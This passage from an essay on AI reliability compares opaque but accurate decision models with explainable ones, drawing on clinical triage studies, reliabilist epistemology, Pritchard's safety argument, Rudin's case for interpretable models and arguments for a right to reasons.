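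*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) gives an example with 546 hospital admissions. The task was diagnosis, which is different from triage, but the method is the same. The system was right in 86.5% of all cases. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, the results split like this (the figures are averages over several runs):

| | Cases | Wrong diagnoses | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
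| System decides | 271 | 4.4 | 1.6% |
| Clinician reviews | 275 | about 69 | about 25% |
| All | 546 | about 74 | 13.5% |

The system would have met a 2% margin while deciding half of the cases and leaving the rest to a clinician. Its confidence, with an AUC of 0.83, was good enough that about 94% of its mistakes would have fallen in the clinician's half, though the system itself became no more accurate. Running it five times and looking for agreement would not have worked, because it usually repeated the same diagnosis whether or not it was right.

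A threshold that worked on past cases may have been lucky, particularly if the hospital tried many and kept the best. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) deals with this by fixing the share of cases to accept, 50% in its main test, before looking at the results. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the accuracy among accepted cases, the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval:

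lower bound = [ p̂ + z²/2m − z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m² ) ] / (1 + z²/m)

Here m is the number of accepted cases, p̂ is the share of them that the system got right, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the system accepted 200 past cases and got 197 right, p̂ is 98.5% but the lower bound is 96.3%. The hospital could be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3.7%, but not yet that it is below 2%.

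Even this guarantee holds only if future patients resemble past ones. You et al. set one of their thresholds so that Jev would ask for unnecessary information in at most 10% of cases, but it did so in 15% of new cases. The margin is also an average over all accepted cases. A system could stay within 2% overall while most of its few mistakes involved heart attacks, so a hospital would need a separate, stricter margin for conditions that kill quickly.

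Letting a model wait when it is unsure fails if the model is confident when it is wrong. *DoC* (2026) trained a model to follow conversations between ambulance crews and patients, and either commit to a diagnosis or wait. When the model waited, its best guess would have been wrong 83% of the time, so its caution was usually justified. But it waited in only 35% of all the cases where its best guess was wrong, and committed to a wrong diagnosis in the other 65%.

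A decision model's probabilities can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), the larger decision models were at least 97% accurate at sorting triage notes into categories. Several fell to 67% when asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", largely because they answered yes for urgent patients who were not in immediate danger. A more precise question raised accuracy by 15 to 25 points. A small model in the same study had a calibration error of only 0.025, which looks excellent, but it achieved this by answering no in 85% of cases, and it missed two thirds of the most urgent emergencies.

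## Whether a track record is enough without an explanation

A decision model that outputs only probabilities gives its users no reasons to examine, so relying on it means relying on its record. Philosophers disagree about whether a record can be enough. In a thought experiment, an *oracle* answers yes-or-no questions, is right 99% of the time and never gives a reason. An *adviser* answers the same questions, is right 90% of the time and always gives faithful reasons. In 1,000 decisions, the oracle makes 10 mistakes and the adviser makes 100.

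### The argument from reliability

The main philosophical defence of relying on the oracle is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed for computer simulations. It adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't true if a bad machine made one good cup by luck. Applied to computers, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

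1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can establish that a computer process is reliable without following its steps.
3. So a person can be justified in believing a result even if nobody can follow the steps behind it.

Durán and Formanek call a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most scientific computing is opaque to humans because it has too many steps to check. If opacity ruled out justified belief, much of modern science would be unjustified.

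The conclusion is about belief, and acting on a belief requires more than being justified in holding it. Someone could be justified in believing the oracle that a wild mushroom is edible and still be wise not to eat it, because a meal isn't worth a 1% risk of fatal poisoning.

Goldman's theory also doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Suppose the oracle arrives in a plain box, next to an identical box that answers at random. On Goldman's view, beliefs based on the oracle are justified from the first answer, even though the owner can't tell which box is which. The theory is therefore little help to an owner deciding whether to rely on a box. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who uses a method to show that a system is reliable must also have reasons to think the method is reliable. This creates a chain of checks, and they acknowledge that they can't say where it ends.

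### Showing that an opaque system is reliable

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for the second premise:

- *Verification* checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and *validation* checks that its results match measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis* compares models built in different ways. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one of them infected 5% to 10% more of the population.
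- *A history of successes and failures* shows which techniques have worked.
- *Expert knowledge* guides the assumptions and the range of results to expect. It is weak evidence by itself.

This list fits simulations better than machine learning. A simulation usually starts from equations that scientists wrote down, so engineers can verify the program against them. A machine-learning model learns its own rule from data. Engineers can verify that the training software worked as intended, but the learned rule may still be bad, so they must rely mostly on validation.

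In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that even high accuracy is not enough. The main example is a 2016 neural network that sorted more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces with an AUC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean it was right about 95% of the time, but AUC doesn't measure that.) Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so facial features give no scientific grounds for the verdict. For Durán, a reliable system must also use sound concepts, and other experts must be able to test and dispute its results.

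Durán presents this as an alternative to looking inside the algorithm, but it still requires some explanation, because someone has to know roughly what a system bases its answers on to judge whether that basis makes sense. This was easy with the face classifier, because faces were its only input, but it would be much harder with an oracle that used a patient's entire medical record.

### The comparison with drugs

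Medicine offers a simpler argument for relying on a track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. The bioethicist Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should generally avoid opaque AI, but calls London's point the best objection to its view.

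The comparison with drugs shows that doctors can reasonably use something they don't understand, but not that an AI system's record is as good as a drug's. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on local patients and records. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the reply that drug trial results are often said to carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. The accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model, for example, varied widely between hospitals.

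Drug trials measure whether patients get better, whereas most studies of AI measure accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate system can lead to worse care if doctors ignore it, which they are more likely to do when they find it opaque. Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time alone, the adviser 90% and the oracle 99%, and that doctors choose when to follow a system without regard to whether it is right. If they follow the adviser in 95% of cases, their decisions will be right 89.5% of the time. They will do equally well by following the oracle in only half of cases, but if they follow it less often than that, they will make more mistakes than they would with the adviser.

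But explanations can also make doctors follow wrong advice. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians seem less able to catch a model's major errors when the model emphasises explainability. The drug comparison therefore supports relying on opaque systems that have passed trials of patient outcomes, though few of them have. London also wants such trials before hospitals adopt a system, so the two sides disagree less about testing than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests.

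### Reliable at what?

Philosophers call the main difficulty with the first premise the *generality problem*. Every decision belongs to many classes of decisions, and a system's reliability can be different in each. Suppose researchers test the oracle on 10,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Mistakes | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With common conditions | 9,800 | 20 | 99.8% |
| With a rare condition | 200 | 80 | 60% |
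| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

All three percentages are correct. For a patient with the rare condition, the relevant figure is 60%, and the adviser is a better choice if it is still right 90% of the time for such patients. But a narrower class isn't always more useful. The narrowest class contains only the patient's own case, where the oracle is either right or wrong, so "reliable" would just mean "right". Small classes also provide little evidence. If the oracle has made no mistakes in five similar cases, its error rate for such cases could still be as high as 45%.

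Reliabilists respond by restricting their claims. Durán says that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgments of local doctors, though the doctors may not always have been right. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines reliability for a stated task and context, and recommends separate results for subgroups because a good average can hide failures in some of them.

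This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine which classes to use. Testers can divide cases by features that they know before the decision and expect to affect accuracy, for example by keeping Waymo's record on surface streets separate from its record on freeways. They can still miss a feature that affects accuracy.

Faithful reasons can help people find such a feature. In one well-known case, a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The network was right about the risk under usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed care could have sent people with asthma home. A good score on old records would not have revealed this danger, but a stated reason such as "lower risk because of asthma" would have made a doctor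 suspicious.

### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Duncan Pritchard accepts that generative AI may usually be right and argues that it is untrustworthy anyway. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, relies on a condition called *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily fail to occur, and fragile if it could. The argument is as follows:

- It is appropriate to trust something only if the outcome one trusts it to produce is safe. A trustworthy source of information therefore could not easily be wrong.
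- Knowledge requires safety too. A person knows something only if they formed the belief in a way that could not easily have made it false.
- Generative AI could easily be wrong, even when it is right.
- So generative AI is untrustworthy, and a person who believes something only because it came from generative AI does not know it.

Pritchard's first example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Another example is someone who concludes from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost. They are almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. They would know if they had read the result in a respected newspaper. According to Pritchard, generative AI resembles the parachute because it produces fluent answers whether or not they are true. It may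 invent a source, or misdescribe a picture after a change too small for people to see.

The conclusion still allows people to use AI. If they check an answer against independent evidence, they can come to know that it is true, because their belief no longer depends on the AI alone.

The parachute example is less convincing than it looks, because a 1% chance of death per jump is terrible however the parachute works. A sensible skydiver would prefer a parachute that barely opens but fails only once in a million jumps to one that opens perfectly but fails once in a hundred. How often a parachute fails therefore seems to matter more than how narrowly it succeeds. Narrow successes are still a warning, because a parachute that barely opens may fail more often in stronger wind.

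Reliabilists can also reply that they never meant reliability in Pritchard's purely statistical sense. For Durán, an instrument is reliable if it would usually give good results in the kinds of cases it is meant for, including cases that haven't come up. Pritchard acknowledges that some philosophers think reliability can entail safety when understood in a non-statistical way, but doubts it. Durán's definition brings reliability closer to safety, but "usually" is still weaker than "could not easily fail", so the oracle could meet Durán's standard and fail Pritchard's.

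The link between safety and knowledge is also disputed. *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* discusses lotteries whose draw could not easily have produced a different winner. A ticket holder who concludes from the odds that the ticket has lost then has a safe belief, but still doesn't seem to know that it has lost. So the ordinary lottery belief may fall short of knowledge for some reason other than a lack of safety.

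The generality problem affects Pritchard's argument as well, because "generative AI" covers answers to very different questions. A current model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" however the user phrases the question, so that answer could not easily have been wrong. If asked for the title of an obscure dissertation, the same model may give different answers to different phrasings. Researchers can partly test for safety by asking the same question many times in slightly different words and checking whether a right answer stays right. Pritchard's conclusion therefore seems too broad to cover all generative AI, but it fits the many unchecked answers that would change with a small change in the prompt.

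Whether the oracle's track record is enough depends on which questions it gets wrong. If all 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers involve one recognisable kind of question, its answers to other questions may be safe. If the mistakes have no pattern, any answer could easily have been wrong.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The thought experiment assumes that requiring reasons lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it often doesn't lower accuracy at all. She recommends *interpretable* models, which are simple enough for people to follow how they reach a result. The alternative is to add a second model that explains an opaque one, but Rudin points out that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original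 model, the original would be unnecessary.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, yet a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on forms this long, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by using interpretable models to find faults in the data.

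Other evidence shows that interpretable models perform only slightly worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable one 0.900. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which interpretable models were less accurate, but the difference was limited. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The gap was larger in the southern European loan data described earlier, where a neural network's AUC was about 0.06 higher than a logistic regression's, though a better interpretable model might have narrowed it.

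All of these examples use data that fit in a spreadsheet. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that interpretable models remain competitive on such data, while deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Rudin thinks developers can make image-reading models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that some fields might need a complete black box. No interpretable model can yet hold a conversation about a patient's symptoms.

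Lenders and courts should therefore try an interpretable model first, because they may not have to choose between accuracy and an explanation. The choice is harder with a chatbot, because the reasons it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer, and there is no simple model to replace it.

Explanations added to opaque models may still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. The experiments described earlier suggest that this depends on whether the reader has something to check the explanation against.

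### When to prefer the oracle or the adviser

If all mistakes are equally bad and nobody can check the answers, the oracle is better than the adviser however high the stakes are. Making each mistake twice as harmful doubles the expected harm from both, so the adviser's is still ten times the oracle's. A paramedic with 30 seconds to choose a treatment should follow the oracle if its record covers similar patients.

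Checking can reverse the result only if the reader catches nearly all of the adviser's 100 mistakes and hardly ever rejects its 900 right answers. The table compares five situations, each with 1,000 decisions. In the last two, a mistake counts as a loss of 1 unit if someone finds it in time to undo it and 100 units if not.

| Situation | Oracle | Adviser | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check | 10 mistakes | 100 mistakes | Oracle |
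| An expert catches 96 of the adviser's mistakes and wrongly rejects 2 right answers | 10 mistakes | 6 mistakes | Adviser |
| Readers check as well as participants in the law-school test study | 10 mistakes | about 150 mistakes | Oracle |
| Mistakes are reversible, and people find 96 of the adviser's but none of the oracle's | cost 1,000 | cost 496 | Adviser |
| The same, but 6 of the oracle's mistakes come to light anyway | cost 406 | cost 496 | Oracle |

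The third row uses the rates from the study of law-school admission questions, in which readers corrected 47.5% of wrong answers and agreed with 89.2% of right ones. The adviser is right far more often than that study's model, so readers who behaved the same way would make more mistakes than if they always followed its advice. Readers might learn to challenge a better adviser less often, so 150 mistakes is probably too high. But the result is consistent with a review of more than 100 studies, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, in which people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone.

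High stakes matter when checking is possible, because they make the effort worthwhile. In the second row, checking 1,000 answers leaves four fewer mistakes than trusting the oracle unchecked. If each check takes ten minutes, that is about 42 hours of work per mistake avoided. This is clearly worth it if a mistake could kill someone, but not if a mistake only means someone sees the wrong advertisement.

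Reasons matter less when people can test the answer. If an AI system supplies the combination to a safe, the owner can try it. Reasons matter more when the user has information that the system lacks. Rudin notes that COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who can see which facts went into the score can tell which other facts to consider.

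If both are available, it may be best to use both systems. If their mistakes are independent, they will give different answers in 108 of 1,000 cases, including 9 of the oracle's 10 mistakes. A person could then review 108 cases instead of 1,000. Real systems often make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on the same data, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

### Trusting a machine or the people behind it

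People say they trust both their doctor and their car, but many philosophers think these are different attitudes. Pritchard cites an influential 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that people can betray our trust, whereas devices can only disappoint us. Baier thought that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which is more than expecting them to perform well. For example, a client who doesn't trust a careless tax adviser may still rely on them because the adviser's boss checks all the work.

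Pritchard applies a weaker condition to sources of information. A person we trust must believe what they tell us. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution teaches it well because her job requires it. Pritchard thinks her pupils should rely on her lessons, but would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe them. In Pritchard's view, generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand its output and so can't believe it. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about understanding, and leaves open whether a future kind of AI could deserve this sort of trust.

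If Baier and Pritchard are right, the oracle can be reliable or unreliable but can't betray anyone, though the company that built it can. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the car failed, and the company then left the dragging out of its first reports. People deciding whether to rely on the car mainly need to know its crash rate and the conditions it was measured under, but to decide whether to trust Cruise, they need to know whether the company is honest and what it does when something goes wrong.

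Most people learn about an AI system's record from the company that made it. Durán and Formanek couldn't say where their chain of checks ends, but for a patient or passenger it often ends with people who could have hidden a failure. Someone who relies on the oracle's 99% accuracy therefore usually has to trust whoever counted its mistakes, unless an independent group has repeated the test.

Ferrario and colleagues ask, while avoiding the word "trust", when a third party such as a patient may accept the output of a doctor working with AI. They argue that the doctor and the AI together must form a reliable process, which depends on training, monitoring and clear responsibility as well as accuracy. The doctor can then be accountable for a decision without the software needing to have goodwill, but only if the doctor can really change the result.

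### Why decision-makers may owe people reasons

A patient who wants a diagnosis may reasonably prefer an accurate system that can't explain its answers. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which groups of ordinary people discuss a policy question. Participants were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in health care than in other areas. Someone refused a loan, parole or a hospital bed is in a different position, because someone else is using the system to decide what they can have. American and European law already gives some of these people a right to reasons for the decision.

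One argument for such a right is that accuracy applies only to questions with a correct answer. The oracle can predict which of two patients is more likely to survive, and its prediction can later be checked against what happened. But it is partly a question of fairness whether the last intensive-care bed should go to that patient or to the one who has waited longer, and no record of correct predictions can settle that. *“Just” accuracy?* argues against London that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

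Families need to know the reasons for a decision to end treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that disputes often arise because doctors haven't made clear whether they want to stop treatment because it can't work or because someone else needs the resources. A family could seek another medical opinion in the first case and ask how the hospital sets its priorities in the second. If the oracle outputs only "stop", the family doesn't know which to do. The paper also considers the reply that an AI's greater accuracy might make up for its lack of transparency, since doctors can explain their predictions but may be wrong more often.

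A system can also be right for a reason nobody should use. Suppose the oracle predicts loan defaults with 99% accuracy, partly by working out applicants' religion from their purchases. Its record would look excellent, and only a faithful account of the decision or a test that varied the purchases would reveal the problem. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is good. The adviser's faithful reasons are explanations in this sense. They may show that a decision was unjustified, which is one of the main reasons to want them.

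Giving reasons doesn't guarantee that fewer people suffer a wrong decision. If the adviser wrongly refuses 100 people and 60 of them use its reasons to win an appeal, 40 wrong refusals remain, compared with 10 from the oracle even if nobody can appeal. The argument for the adviser is then that people are entitled to answer a decision about them, which has to be weighed against 30 more wrong refusals. An institution can reduce this conflict by using the oracle for predictions and having a person make the decision, give reasons for it and hear appeals. That person could explain the rule that turned the prediction into a decision, but not why the oracle made the prediction.

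People don't always meet the standard critics set for machines either. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer's sincere explanation may therefore be no more faithful than a chatbot's. But an applicant can question the officer, and an employer or a court can hold the officer responsible for the answer.
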